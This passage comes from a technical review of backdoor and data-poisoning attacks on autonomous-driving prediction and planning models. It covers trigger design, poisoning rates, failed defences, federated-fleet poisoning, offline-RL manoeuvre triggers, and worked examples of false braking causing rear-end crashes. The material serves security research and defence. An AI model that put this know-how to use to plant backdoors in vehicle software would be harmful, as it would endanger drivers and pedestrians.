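HiVT was the most accurate of the four Argoverse models and also the easiest to attack. Its final error was 5.21 metres in triggered scenes, compared with 0.96 metres for the clean model in ordinary scenes. Errors this low on clean data suggest that the researchers scored only the best of several forecasts. If so, the triggered result is worse than it looks, because even the best forecast was usually far from the true path.

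A general loss of quality can't explain most of the attack's success. HiVT's error grew by less than half a metre in 95.3% of ordinary scenes, so it grew by more than a metre in at most 4.7% of them. With the trigger present, it grew by more than a metre in 91% of scenes.

Pourkeshavarz and colleagues describe the attack as unnoticeable, which is fair for HiVT. Its error in ordinary scenes rose from 0.66 to 0.75 metres, which would be hard to spot for a company that had never trained the same model on clean data. The description fits the other Argoverse models less well. MMTransformer's error more than doubled, and LaneGCN's rose by more than half. A company that compared its results with the published ones would probably ask why its errors were so much larger.

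The choice of surrogate also affects error in ordinary scenes. TNT's error there rose from 0.95 to 2.09 metres when the attacker used HiVT as the surrogate, but only to 1.14 metres with MMTransformer. Attack success was nearly the same in both cases. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's model can't know in advance which surrogate will keep this increase small, so the best results in the table are somewhat better than such an attacker should expect.

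Knowing the victim's architecture makes the attack stronger. In the supplement, Pourkeshavarz and colleagues report that attack success against HiVT rose from 91% to 96% when the surrogate was also HiVT, trained with different settings. Clean accuracy also rose, from 95% to 98%. For MMTransformer, attack success rose from 79% to 86%. Attackers are more likely to know the architecture when autonomous driving companies start from published models.

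### With less data and with a different kind of map

A data supplier may be able to alter only part of a company's training data. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues simulated this by giving the attacker access to a random share of the Argoverse training set.

| Share the attacker could reach | HiVT: clean accuracy / attack success | MMTransformer: clean accuracy / attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% / 91% | 84% / 79% |
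| 80% | 94% / 91% | 78% / 80% |
| 50% | 83% / 86% | 71% / 72% |

When the attacker had access to only half the data, the attack still worked in most triggered scenes but did much more damage to ordinary forecasts. The researchers attribute this damage to their optimisation, which prioritises the trigger's effect over concealment. No experiment gave the attacker less than half the data, and a random half is a fairly generous form of partial access because it contains the same mixture of streets and manoeuvres as the whole dataset. A supplier that had recorded only one city would have less representative data.

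Pourkeshavarz and colleagues also tested the attack on Trajectron++ and AgentFormer, two older prediction models that take the map as an image. The six main victims and the surrogates take lanes as lists of points. The researchers prepared the poison with PGP as the surrogate and trained both image-based models on it. They report high attack success and high clean accuracy at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, with the usual trade-off between the two at higher rates. Bends in lanes are visible in both formats, and these results are the best evidence that the attack does not depend on a detail of how one family of models encodes lanes.

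### What counts as a success

The researchers derive the 1-metre threshold from an average lane width of 3.7 metres and an average car width of 1.7 metres, which leave 1 metre on each side of a car in the middle of its lane. A forecast shifted sideways by more than that places the car partly in another lane.

But ADE and FDE also include error along the road. If the clean model's forecast is exact and the poisoned model's forecast keeps the car in its lane but ends three metres short, the scene counts as a successful attack under FDE, even though a planner might not act any differently. A forecast that swerves right when the attacker wanted it to swerve left also counts. Neither measure shows how close the forecast came to the planted response. Messaoud and colleagues reported that distance for AutoBot.

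The results therefore show that an attacker can spoil forecasts on demand, but not how much control the attacker has over what the model predicts instead. Some control is likely, because the attack loss pulls the forecast towards a particular false future. An attacker who wants to cause an emergency stop, for example, needs the predicted trajectory to enter the ego vehicle's path, and a large error in any other direction may be useless.

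Two tables in the November 2023 preprint report the same sixteen success rates, although one varies the number of attacking vehicles from one to four and the other varies the poisoning rate from 5% to 50%. Four of the rates should match, because one attacking vehicle at a 5% poisoning rate is the baseline in each experiment. The other twelve come from different experiments, so their agreement to two decimal places is almost certainly a copying error.

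The table for the number of attacking vehicles is probably the correct one. The paper reports gains of about 7 percentage points for HiVT and MMTransformer when discussing that experiment, which fits the printed numbers, and the labels on a chart of the poisoning-rate results seem to differ from the poisoning-rate table. If the vehicle table is correct, adding attacking vehicles raises HiVT's attack success from 91% to 98% but cuts its clean accuracy from 95% to 71%, a loss that outweighs the gain for an attacker who wants to stay hidden. Higher poisoning rates plausibly make the attack stronger, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

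The duplication does not affect the baseline results. The supplement to the conference version repeats the main HiVT figures, including the 0.75 and 3.67 metre errors.

That supplement also has a mix-up. Its table of results under stricter thresholds gives HiVT a clean accuracy of 91.11% and an attack success of 95.30% at the standard thresholds, but the main results have these two numbers the other way round. Swapping the column headings would not fix the table, because the thresholds printed in each column match its current heading. Every figure in the table is above 84%, so the attack still works under the stricter thresholds, however the error arose.

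The same reversal affects a test of imperfect driving. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues sorted Argoverse's trajectories into 64 groups and added random noise to the test tracks, matched to the variation within each group. As printed, attack success fell from 95% to 90%. If the labels are reversed, it fell from 91% to 83%. Either way, the trigger does not need perfect execution, at least in a simulation with random noise. A human driver's errors, or a tracker that smooths out small movements, might distort the trigger more systematically.

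In this test, the poisoned model's clean accuracy stayed at 83% or higher, depending on the labels, even with noise in the ordinary scenes. This suggests that the model responds to something more specific than irregular motion, and that poisoning did not make it fragile to unusual tracks in general.

### Comparing the lanes with an independent map

The disguise works only if nobody compares the road in a poisoned scene with other records of the same street. A bend that exists only in the poisoned scene would contradict those records, and a company could look for such contradictions before training. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues did not test this check. The other defences they tried had little effect, but those examine vehicle tracks or the training process without verifying that the lanes are real.

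A basic version of the check would compare the lanes in each training scene with those on a trusted map of the same location and measure the largest sideways gap. The researchers' curve implies shifts of several metres, far more than the error of a good road survey. The attacker could choose gentler bends, but these would hide less. If the check flagged any gap above half a metre, a false future could stray at most about 1.5 metres from the centre of the true lane. That is half a metre of undetected bend plus the metre of free space beside a car. It could not reach the middle of the next lane, 3.7 metres away. Smaller bends would also give the attacker less freedom to align the gradients.

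The check doesn't have to be very sensitive, since the attack needs so many altered scenes. If it caught only one in a hundred, it would still flag about a hundred of the 10,300 altered scenes in the Argoverse experiment. These would have to stand out from false alarms caused by roadworks, recent road changes and positioning errors, but a hundred smooth bends on streets that are really straight should be fairly easy to notice.

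Altered lanes could sometimes be detected without an outside map. The original Argoverse dataset has a single map for each of its two cities, so lanes altered for one scene would differ from the shared map. Where vehicles have recorded a street several times, most of the scenes would show it without the added bend. nuScenes also includes camera images that show the real lane markings.

Each of these checks depends on knowing where the scene took place. Developers often convert recordings into a compact form before training, with all positions measured relative to the target vehicle. A supplier who delivers only this form can leave out the location, so a buyer who wants to verify the roads would have to ask for the original coordinates.

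The reference map also has to come from a source the attacker cannot tamper with. If the same supplier provides both the recordings and the map, both can be false and still agree. Software that finds lanes in camera images could also serve as the reference, but it has to be trustworthy too. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) uses naturalistic poisoning to plant backdoors in that kind of software that shift every lane sideways, rotate lanes or make them disappear.

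Checking the vehicle's map would not stop the attack by Pourkeshavarz and colleagues, because the false lanes were only in the training data and the map itself can be accurate. *Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Models Under Map-Based Attacks* (Zheng, Ying and colleagues, 2023) studies attackers who interfere with the map a model uses when it makes a prediction. An accurate onboard map would stop those attackers.

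A map comparison would not catch every poisoned scene either. A false future in which the car brakes to a stop in its own lane already fits the road, so an attacker who plants it directly, as Messaoud and colleagues did, has no reason to move the lanes.

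## How a false prediction changes what the car does

A wrong forecast does no harm until the ego vehicle acts on it. Messaoud et al. and Pourkeshavarz et al., who ran the two main backdoor studies, measured prediction error without connecting their models to a planner, so neither study reports collisions. The evidence on how a vehicle responds to a wrong forecast comes from how planners work, test-time attacks, and real crashes in which nobody had tampered with the model.

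### How a planner scores candidate paths

A planner generates candidate paths for the next few seconds and computes a cost for each. Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, describe the usual form: the planner minimises the total cost over the coming time steps while respecting the vehicle's physical limits, the traffic rules and the need to avoid collisions. The forecasts determine which paths look likely to cause a collision. In simplified form, the cost of a candidate path $c$ is

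$$J(c)=D(c)+K\sum_j p_j\,H_j(c)$$

where $D(c)$ is the cost of delay and discomfort, $p_j$ is the probability of forecast $j$, and $K$ is the penalty for a collision. $H_j(c)$ is 1 if the path would hit another road user in that forecast and 0 if it would not.

In the street scene from the first section, the ego vehicle is about to pass a slower car in the right lane. Suppose the penalty is 6 for hard braking and 100 for a collision, and driving on has no delay penalty. If the predictor gives the slower car a 1% chance of moving left, the expected penalty for driving on is 1, and the ego vehicle passes. If a backdoor raises that chance to 30%, the expected penalty rises to 30, and the ego vehicle brakes. Braking has the lower expected penalty whenever the chance is above 6%, so a false forecast can cause braking even if the predictor rates another forecast as more likely.

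Some planners use only the most probable forecast for each road user. Bouzidi and colleagues tested one of these, called MPCC, and a contingency planner called RBMPCC, which prepares a separate plan for each of several possible futures. These plans all begin with the same movements, so the vehicle can wait to choose between them until it has more information.

An attacker can make MPCC brake only by making the false trajectory the most probable one. A planner that considers several futures may brake for a single false alternative, but hiding a real danger from it is harder, because the attacker has to remove the danger from every forecast with a significant probability.

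### Why equal errors can differ in danger

Forecast errors of the same size add the same amount to average displacement error (ADE), but their effect on the planner can depend on their direction. Two cars 1.7 metres wide, centred in adjacent 3.7-metre lanes, have 2 metres of space between them. If a forecast places the neighbouring car 2.5 metres too far towards the ego vehicle, the two cars appear to overlap and the planner has to respond. If it places the car 2.5 metres too far away to the side, the planner can carry on. If it places the car 2.5 metres too far along the road, the car still appears in its own lane.

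Zhang and colleagues therefore measured deviations to the left, right, front and rear separately in their test-time attacks. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) also studied test-time attacks in *AdvDO*, and one of their measures weights each error by its effect on the plan. The weight depends on how fast the planner's cost changes when the predicted position moves.

Their attack on the AgentFormer model raised ordinary ADE by 85%, from 1.83 to 3.39 metres, but raised weighted ADE by only 49%. Much of the extra error was apparently in predicting road users or movements that hardly affected the ego vehicle's plan.

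### Braking for a cut-in that never happens

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) when a backdoor makes its predictor forecast that the slower car will cut in. The ego vehicle brakes at 6 metres per second squared until it stops. Another car is following 20 metres behind at the same speed, and its driver brakes equally hard 1.5 seconds later.

The follower goes through the same change of speed as the ego vehicle, but 1.5 seconds later. The gap therefore shrinks by the reaction time multiplied by the speed lost:

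$$1.5\ \text{s}\times 15\ \text{m/s}=22.5\ \text{m}$$

The gap is only 20 metres, so the follower hits the stopped ego vehicle at about 5.5 metres per second (20 km/h). The attacker's car does not have to touch either vehicle.

By the same calculation, the false forecast has to keep the ego vehicle braking for at least 2.2 seconds to cause a collision. In that time the ego vehicle loses 13.3 metres per second, which is enough for the follower to close the 20-metre gap. If a corrected forecast ends the braking after half a second, the ego vehicle loses 3 metres per second and the gap shrinks by only 4.5 metres. With a follower only 10 metres behind, 1.1 seconds of braking is enough to cause a collision.

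Zhang and colleagues produced this kind of false cut-in with a test-time attack. They shifted the past positions of a car driving beside the ego vehicle by at most half a metre. The forecast's average leftward error grew from 0.18 to 1.27 metres, and the predicted path crossed the ego vehicle's own. Under planning rules like those in Baidu's Apollo software, the ego vehicle would then try to stop before the crossing point. Stopping in time would require a deceleration of 12 metres per second squared, more than ordinary tyres can provide on a dry road.

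Training the predictor to resist such attacks reduced the error to 0.91 metres and halved the required deceleration to 6 metres per second squared, which is still as hard as the braking in the worked example. Zhang and colleagues also reproduced the attack on Apollo 6.0 in a driving simulator.

### Missing a cut-in that does happen

In the opposite case, a car really does cut in and the predictor fails to forecast it. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 metres per second and the other car enters its lane 12 metres ahead at 10 metres per second. The gap closes by 5 metres every second until the ego vehicle responds. If it starts braking after a delay of $d$ seconds, the constant deceleration it needs to match the other car's speed just before touching it is

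$$a=\frac{5^2}{2\,(12-5d)}$$

| Delay (s) | Gap when braking starts (m) | Deceleration needed (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 7 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 6.3 |

After a one-second delay, the ego vehicle can still avoid the other car by braking gently. After two seconds it has to brake hard, and after 2.4 seconds the cars touch. If the other car had entered only 6 metres ahead, a one-second delay would require a deceleration of 12.5 metres per second squared, so braking alone could not prevent the collision.

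A backdoor could cause such a delay by making the model predict that the other car will stay in its lane or move away. Messaoud and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes AutoBot predict a curve to the right. This would have the same effect if the car actually moved left, but they did not test that case.

*Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (Hagenus, 2024) examined the same danger with test-time attacks. Earlier attacks changed a car's past motion and compared the resulting forecast with the car's original future motion. Hagenus changed the future motion as well, while keeping the whole path drivable and close to the original manoeuvre. This produced scenes in which the forecast looked safe but the car's actual path led to a collision. A search only for forecasts that look dangerous would miss these cases.

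### What limits the harm

Both worked examples depend on the ego vehicle acting on a wrong forecast for a second or more, but it normally receives new observations and replans several times a second. The AdvDO experiments give some idea of how much this replanning helps. Cao and colleagues fed attacked forecasts to a rule-based planner and to one that optimises its path under a model of the vehicle's motion. The vehicle either followed a single six-second plan or replanned every half-second.

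| Outcome, out of 150 scenes | One six-second plan | New plan every 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions, rule-based planner | 26 | 12 |
| Collisions, optimising planner | 10 | 7 |
| Off the road, optimising planner | 43 | 23 |

Replanning roughly halved two of the three figures, though collisions with the optimising planner fell by less. Replanning also changed the attacker's task, because a single manoeuvre had to mislead six forecasts in a row. The main results don't include collision counts for the same scenes without an attack, so some of these failures may have had other causes. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths whatever the ego vehicle did. In one illustrated case, the ego vehicle stopped because of a false forecast and another vehicle hit it from behind, but a real driver might have braked.

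New observations help the car less if the attack keeps working as they arrive. Zhang and colleagues found that a test-time attack becomes weaker when it has to last, because the same driven path must mislead every forecast, and a path that works well for one can work badly for the next. On the Apolloscape dataset, an attack on a single forecast shifted it sideways by 2.49 metres on average, while an attack on every forecast over three seconds shifted them by only 0.95 metres.

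A backdoor does not necessarily have this weakness. If the trigger is a car in a particular place, the attacker can stay there and keep the trigger in every new input. A braking trigger is harder to maintain because the trigger car's stop takes as long as the past motion that AutoBot receives. The input therefore contains the complete stop only briefly, then increasingly shows a stationary car. The model might still respond to part of the pattern, but the two main backdoor studies did not measure how long the false forecast would last. In the braking example with a 20-metre gap, a system that replans ten times a second would have to keep braking through about 22 successive forecasts.

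A planner can also reduce the danger by considering several possible futures. Bouzidi and colleagues ran their two planners in 50 recorded scenes where the ego vehicle had to interact with other road users. The prediction models they used included AutoBot and Wayformer. Messaoud's team has planted backdoors in both models, but these copies were clean.

| Predictor | Collisions, most probable future only | Collisions, several futures |
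|---|---|---|
| AutoBot | 14% | 8% |
| Wayformer | 14% | 6% |
| Perfect forecasts | 12% | 2% |

Each scene counts for two percentage points, so the differences between predictors are small. The choice of planner mattered more. Even with perfect forecasts (bottom row), the planner that used one future collided in six scenes, compared with one for the contingency planner. The contingency planner also drove more slowly, which probably explains part of its advantage. With AutoBot, it averaged 8.2 metres per second, compared with 9.5 for the planner that used one future.

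Contingency planning can protect against a backdoor only if at least one forecast is still roughly right. It would not have helped in the AutoBot scene where every forecast turned in the planted direction.

A separate emergency braking system can respond to the measured distance and speed of an object ahead without predicting its path. In the missed cut-in, it could start braking once the other car was in the lane, although it might have little time left. It would not help when the planner brakes for a falsely predicted cut-in, because it can add braking but does not cancel the planner's braking.

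### Crashes that involved wrong predictions

Wrong predictions have contributed to crashes on public roads. The following cases show how an error can get past the protections just described, though none of them involved a backdoor.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the automated system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was travelling at 45 mph (20 metres per second), so steady braking at just under 2 metres per second squared from that moment would have stopped it in time.

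The system classified her first as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a cyclist. Whenever an object's classification changed, the system discarded its earlier positions when predicting its path. It could therefore predict that an object newly classified as a bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane, even if the object had been moving across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary. The system kept observing her throughout the approach, but the reclassifications stopped it from using those observations to work out where she was going.

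The system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. The car was travelling at about 39 mph, so stopping in the remaining distance would have required braking at roughly 7.3 metres per second squared, slightly above Uber's limit of 7. Uber also limited how quickly braking could increase, so reaching the maximum would have taken 1.4 seconds.

Two other design choices removed protection that might have helped. In an emergency, the system suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard, because Uber was worried about false alarms. If it then calculated that a collision was unavoidable, it did not brake hard to reduce the impact. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. Uber relied on the operator to intervene, but she was looking at her phone.

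The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. The wrong path prediction was one of several failures that led to the crash. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassifying it. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators the revised system would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact.

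In March 2023, a Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Cruise told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, that its software could wrongly predict the movement of articulated vehicles. According to the company, the robotaxi lost sight of the front section of the bus but kept relying on that section's predicted motion. It braked too late for the rear section, which was slowing directly ahead. Cruise recalled 300 vehicles to update their software.

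In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle across two lanes. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. When Waymo recalled 444 vehicles in February 2024, it attributed both collisions to a wrong prediction of the pickup's motion, caused by its unusual angle to the tow truck. Replanning did not prevent either collision, because each new observation included the same unusual angle. An attacker who holds a position trigger in place could likewise keep the prediction wrong each time the car replans. The second collision shows that cars running the same software can fail in the same way, and a backdoor in a shared model would be present throughout a fleet.

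In April 2025, an empty robotaxi operated by Zoox, a company owned by Amazon, collided in Las Vegas with a car that had approached slowly from the side and then stopped. The robotaxi had responded as if the car would keep moving. Zoox recalled 270 vehicles the following month because their software could wrongly predict another car's movement.

### Attacks on other cars' forecasts and newer driving tests

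With an untampered model, an attacker mostly influences the forecast for the attacker's own car. In the AdvDO experiments, AgentFormer's average error for the other road users was 2.03 metres under attack and 1.83 metres without an attack, though the errors for a few nearby cars may have been larger. In a backdoored AutoBot model, by contrast, a car braking behind the target nearly doubled the error in the forecast for the target.

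Training a predictor on manipulated tracks as well as ordinary ones can protect the planner from test-time attacks. In the planning tests in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2022), this training eliminated the collisions and departures from the road that the attack had caused with the standard model. Like other training against small input changes, it would not necessarily remove a backdoor.

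Not all attack studies test the effect on planning. Zheng and colleagues altered the map that the model used and raised its prediction error by 29 to 110%, but they did not test how a vehicle would respond. *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey published in May 2026, still uses *AdvDO* as its example of an attack that misleads planners through false forecasts.

Newer driving tests mostly use end-to-end models, which turn camera images into a path for the ego vehicle. In *Driving in Corner Case*, Geng, Du and colleagues (2025) tested two of these models, UniAD and VAD, in closed loop on 500 segments of recorded traffic. They first let the model drive through a segment and recorded its path. Then they repeated the segment with another vehicle on a new trajectory, chosen to be plausible, smooth and likely to cause an early collision. The share of segments that UniAD completed fell from 87% to 40%,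 and VAD's fell from 81% to 41%.

These results show that the models cope badly with aggressive drivers, but provide little evidence about deceptive forecasts. The other vehicle actually drove into the ego vehicle's path, and the selection method does not guarantee that a better driver could have avoided it.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Challenger*, addressed the second problem by discarding any scene in which the ego vehicle would have collided on its originally recorded path. They generated videos of the remaining scenes and tested four end-to-end models on them. VAD's average collision rate over three seconds rose from 0.26% on the ordinary recordings to 7.05%, and SparseDrive's rose from 0.11% to 1.03%. Generated videos of normal traffic gave rates of only 0.37% and 0.16%, so the artificial images explain little of the increase. However, the models' outputs did not steer the ego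 vehicle, so the tests could not show whether it would have recovered.

### How well prediction error forecasts driving performance

The main backdoor results are prediction errors, but in ordinary models, prediction errors do not track driving performance very closely.

Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, tested eight predictors with two planners in a simulator where other road users reacted to the ego vehicle. They combined safety, speed and comfort into one score. Because the more advanced planner rarely had collisions, they counted any distance below 1 metre as a safety failure. Average displacement error (ADE) on a fixed dataset did not correlate significantly with this score. With the more advanced planner, driving appeared to improve as prediction error increased, but that trend was not significant either.

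The mismatch arose mainly because a vehicle's forecasts change the traffic it later has to predict. If a forecast makes the ego vehicle slow down, the car behind slows too, and the next forecast starts from a situation that is not in the recording. When Tran and colleagues measured ADE during the simulated drives, it correlated strongly with the driving score. The effect of forecasts on later traffic accounted for 77% of the mismatch with the simpler planner and 70% with the more advanced one.

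The time a predictor takes to compute its forecasts also mattered. HiVT, the model that Pourkeshavarz and colleagues attacked most successfully, took 24 times as long as a method that assumed constant velocity, which left the planner less time to search for a good path. HiVT scored 0.616 when the simulation ran in real time, while the constant-velocity method scored 0.753. When the simulation ran thirty times more slowly, the scores were almost equal, at 0.753 for HiVT and 0.761 for the constant-velocity method.

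Bouzidi and colleagues found a similar mismatch with newer models. A version of the Motion Transformer predictor with 86% fewer parameters ranked fifth on prediction accuracy, but it had the best driving score of any learned model when paired with the contingency planner. The planner that used a single predicted future also drove worse when the forecasts kept changing from moment to moment. Tran and colleagues found only a weak link between such instability and driving performance, possibly because the two studies used different planners.

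The result also depends on how researchers measure the error. For models that output steering, throttle and brake commands directly, *Addressing the Waypoint-Action Gap in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Vehicle Motion Models* (2026) compared errors in the commands with errors in the path those commands would produce. The path errors were generally better indicators of success in closed-loop driving. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a review of the field, notes that prediction benchmarks usually assume perfect tracking of other road users and ignore how planners use the forecasts.

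Backdoors can still be harmful despite the weak correlation. These studies compared ordinary models, whose errors point in many directions and often concern road users that do not affect the ego vehicle. An attacker can choose the situation and tries to choose the direction of the error. Errors caused by backdoors are also larger. Bouzidi and colleagues found that driving with the contingency planner remained robust up to an ADE of about 1.3 metres over six seconds, counting the best of six forecasts. The attack by Pourkeshavarz and colleagues raised HiVT's ADE to 3.67 metres over only three seconds.

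## Backdoors in models that plan the car's own path

In the attacks described so far, a false forecast for another car matters only if the planner acts on it. An end-to-end model outputs the ego vehicle's path, or its steering and braking, without a separate planner, so an attacker who poisons the training data can plant a dangerous manoeuvre directly.

Mistakes are harder to identify when a model plans the car's own path than when it forecasts what other cars will do. If a predictor forecasts that another car will stop and that car keeps going, engineers can find the mistake in the next few seconds of tracking data. If an end-to-end model swerves left, they can see the swerve in the recording, but someone has to judge whether the car had a reason for it. A planner can also give a false forecast little weight, whereas a path planted by a backdoor goes straight to the controller unless a separate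 layer, like the onboard one Waymo describes, checks it first.

Some models fall between these two designs. They forecast how the whole scene will develop and use that internal forecast to choose a path. The forecast is a large array of numbers instead of a list of positions for each car, so engineers have to convert it into images before they can look at it.

### A backdoor from a few cars in a fleet

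In federated learning, cars train a shared model without uploading their recordings. A server sends out the current model, each car trains it further on its own data, and the server averages the returned weights into a new version. This saves bandwidth and keeps recordings private, and Toyota and Ford have explored it. But the server never sees the training data, so an attacker who controls a few of the cars can poison their data unobserved.

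Garg, Jönsson and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving*, tested a backdoor in a model that predicts the ego vehicle's path from one camera image, a task they call vehicle trajectory prediction. The model outputs the path as 17 points at increasing distances. In training, the correct answer is the route the car actually drove, taken from its positioning data.

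In their Off-Track Attack, the malicious cars paste a red square into 30% of their images and bend the last five points of the matching paths to the right. They train honestly on the other 70%. The simulated fleet had 40 cars, four of them malicious, and the server drew ten at random in each of 30 rounds. The chance that a round included no malicious car was

$$\frac{\binom{36}{10}}{\binom{40}{10}}\approx 0.30$$

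About 21 of the 30 rounds (70%) would therefore include at least one. On average across the fleet, only 3% of the images carried the trigger.

The server can defend itself with robust aggregation, discarding or down-weighting suspicious updates before averaging. Multi-Krum, FLTrust and PCA Defence look for updates that differ from the others or from one the server trained itself. LFR and Loss Defence remove the updates that most increase the error on a set of images held by the server. LossFusion, which the researchers built, runs both separately and keeps whichever result has the lower error.

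| Defence | Error on ordinary images | Error on images with the square | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.19 | 3.52 | 0.33 |
| Multi-Krum | 3.24 | 3.30 | 0.06 |
| Loss Defence | 2.99 | 3.18 | 0.19 |
| LossFusion | 3.08 | 3.28 | 0.20 |
| PCA Defence | 3.27 | 3.48 | 0.21 |
| FLTrust | 3.01 | 3.40 | 0.39 |
| LFR | 2.92 | 3.31 | 0.39 |

Each figure is an average over five training runs. The paper reports an increase of 0.33 for LFR, but the two scores it gives differ by 0.39.

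The square did more damage with FLTrust and LFR than with no defence. Multi-Krum looks best in the table, but when Garg and colleagues inspected individual paths, the model still turned when the square was present. Loss Defence and LossFusion cut the increase by about 40%. The researchers call these two effective in one passage, but their conclusion elsewhere that no defence countered the attack fits the numbers better.

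The defences fail because the malicious cars train mostly on honest data, so their updates resemble honest ones. The resulting model also does well on the server's images, which contain no red squares. The same defences worked much better against crude sabotage. When malicious cars multiplied the correct paths by −100, the error rose from 3.1 to 7.9 without a defence, and LossFusion brought it back to 3.0. A defence against a backdoor also has to work in every round, because if it misses one malicious update, the server sends the backdoor to the whole fleet with the next version.

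The measured effect is small, however. The error appears to be in metres, so the square added about a third of a metre per point on average. If the whole increase came from the five altered points, the error at each grew by about 1.1 metres. Those points lie roughly 95 to 155 metres ahead, assuming the printed formula contains an obvious mistake. A car travelling at 15 metres per second needs more than six seconds to reach the nearest of them and would replan many times on the way. The attack did not alter the nearer part of the path, which determines how the car steers now. The study also gives no score for a model without the backdoor on images with the square, and such a model might do slightly worse on them too.

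One test outside the dataset used a photograph of a person on a road in Singapore holding up a computer screen that showed the trigger. The researchers also made a copy with both the person and the trigger edited out. A poisoned model trained with LossFusion produced a reasonable path on the edited copy, but on the original its path went right, away from the intended direction. Either the person or the trigger could have caused the difference.

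### Two passing cars as the trigger

Like Messaoud and colleagues, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) used other cars' manoeuvres as triggers in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, but they attacked a model that drives the car. They also let the poisoned model steer a simulated car.

The attack targeted an agent trained by offline reinforcement learning. Such an agent learns from a fixed collection of recorded drives in which every action has a reward, and it tries to choose the actions that lead to the highest total reward. Its input is a list of 259 numbers giving the car's own motion, the direction of the route and the distances to surrounding vehicles, and its output is steering and throttle. The simulator, MetaDrive, supplies the input numbers directly, so the agent does not process raw sensor data, although the paper calls it end-to-end.

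In the simplest of the three main triggers, two cars pass the ego vehicle at the same time, one on each side. In the other two, one car overtakes while a second either passes or brakes. The planted response is to suddenly turn left or brake. The attacker adds drives containing the trigger until they make up 10% of the data, replaces the ego vehicle's correct actions with the planted ones, and adjusts the rewards so that the agent learns them.

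**Specifying the manoeuvre.** Chen and colleagues described the manoeuvre in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about when things happen. Drawing many paths by hand would be slow, since two cars have to be in the right places at the right times. The language has operators for "eventually" and "always", each with a time window, and connectives such as "and". The passing trigger requires that each car eventually enters its own target region within its own window.

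Software converts the statement into a score, which is positive if a drive satisfies it and negative if it does not. Suppose each region extends *r* metres either side of a centre *c* along the road, and the window runs from 3 to 5 seconds. In simplified form, the score for car *i* at position $x_i(t)$, and for the pair, is

$$\rho_i=\max_{3\le t\le 5}\big(r-|x_i(t)-c|\big),\qquad \rho=\min(\rho_1,\rho_2)$$

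The maximum stands for "eventually", since one good moment is enough, and the minimum stands for "and", since both cars have to succeed. With *r* = 2, a car that gets as close as 0.5 metres to the centre scores 1.5, while one that gets no closer than 6 metres scores −4. The pair then scores −4, so the manoeuvre has failed. A search runs simulated drives with different starting positions and speeds until the score is positive.

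Agents trained only on drives with the trigger and ordinary drives also swerved when a single car passed, because a single pass looks much like a double one and nothing in the training data penalised treating them alike. Chen and colleagues therefore added an equal number of near-miss drives, in which the manoeuvre scored well below zero and the ego vehicle drove normally. An agent that reacts to any passing car makes mistakes on these drives, so it has to learn the combination.

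In near-miss scenes, agents trained without these examples failed to finish 78 to 100% of their trips. Agents trained with them failed to finish 13% or fewer, and still responded to the real trigger about as reliably. When the researchers included near-misses even closer to the trigger, the backdoor became less reliable. Failures under the braking-and-overtaking trigger fell from 90 to 79%, probably because the agent was learning opposite responses to almost identical scenes.

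The table shows the share of 100 simulated trips that the ego vehicle did not complete when the planted response was a left turn. The agents used Coptidice, a training method that does well on these maps.

| Situation | Easy map | Medium map | Hard map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean agent, no trigger | 0% | 23% | 18% |
| Poisoned agents, no trigger | 0% | 15–34% | 21–33% |
| Two cars pass together | 100% | 100% | 100% |
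| One car passes, one overtakes | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| One car brakes, one overtakes | 90% | 73% | 56% |

Another table in the paper swaps the 89% and the 100% for the overtaking trigger between the medium and hard maps, so small differences between those columns mean little.

A car can fail to finish its trip by crashing or by braking and never continuing. Chen and colleagues describe agents that turn left and hit the roadside. When the planted response was sudden braking, the double pass again kept the car from finishing any trip.

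Agents trained in other ways were less vulnerable. An agent trained to imitate the recorded driving failed 31% of trips on the hard map with the trigger and 35% without it, so the backdoor had no visible effect there. On the easy map, the same method failed 90% of trips with the trigger and 33% without it. CDT, a method designed for safer driving, failed 65 to 73% of trips with the trigger and 15 to 34% without it.

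Chen and colleagues also tried two defences during training. Smoothing abrupt changes in the recorded actions cut the failures caused by planted braking from 100% to between 21% and 31%, but planted left turns still ended every trip. The other defence, which limits how much any one example can change the weights and adds random noise, stopped neither the braking nor the left turns.

The researchers searched recordings of American traffic from 2005 and 2006 and found that 0.13% of passing events were double passes of the kind that triggers the backdoor. They call this uncommon, which is true for a single car. A car passed 20 times a day would meet the trigger by accident about once every 38 days. But a fleet of 1,000 such cars would meet it about 26 times a day, and a company would surely investigate that many unexplained swerves. The estimate is rough because the recordings cover only four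 sites.

The backdoor is also less specific than its designers wanted. They tried to make it respond only to cars passing at 60 mph, but it responded at speeds from 25 to 80 mph, and adding near-miss examples at other speeds did not help. This makes the attack easier, since the drivers would not need to hold an exact speed, but it also makes accidental activation more likely.

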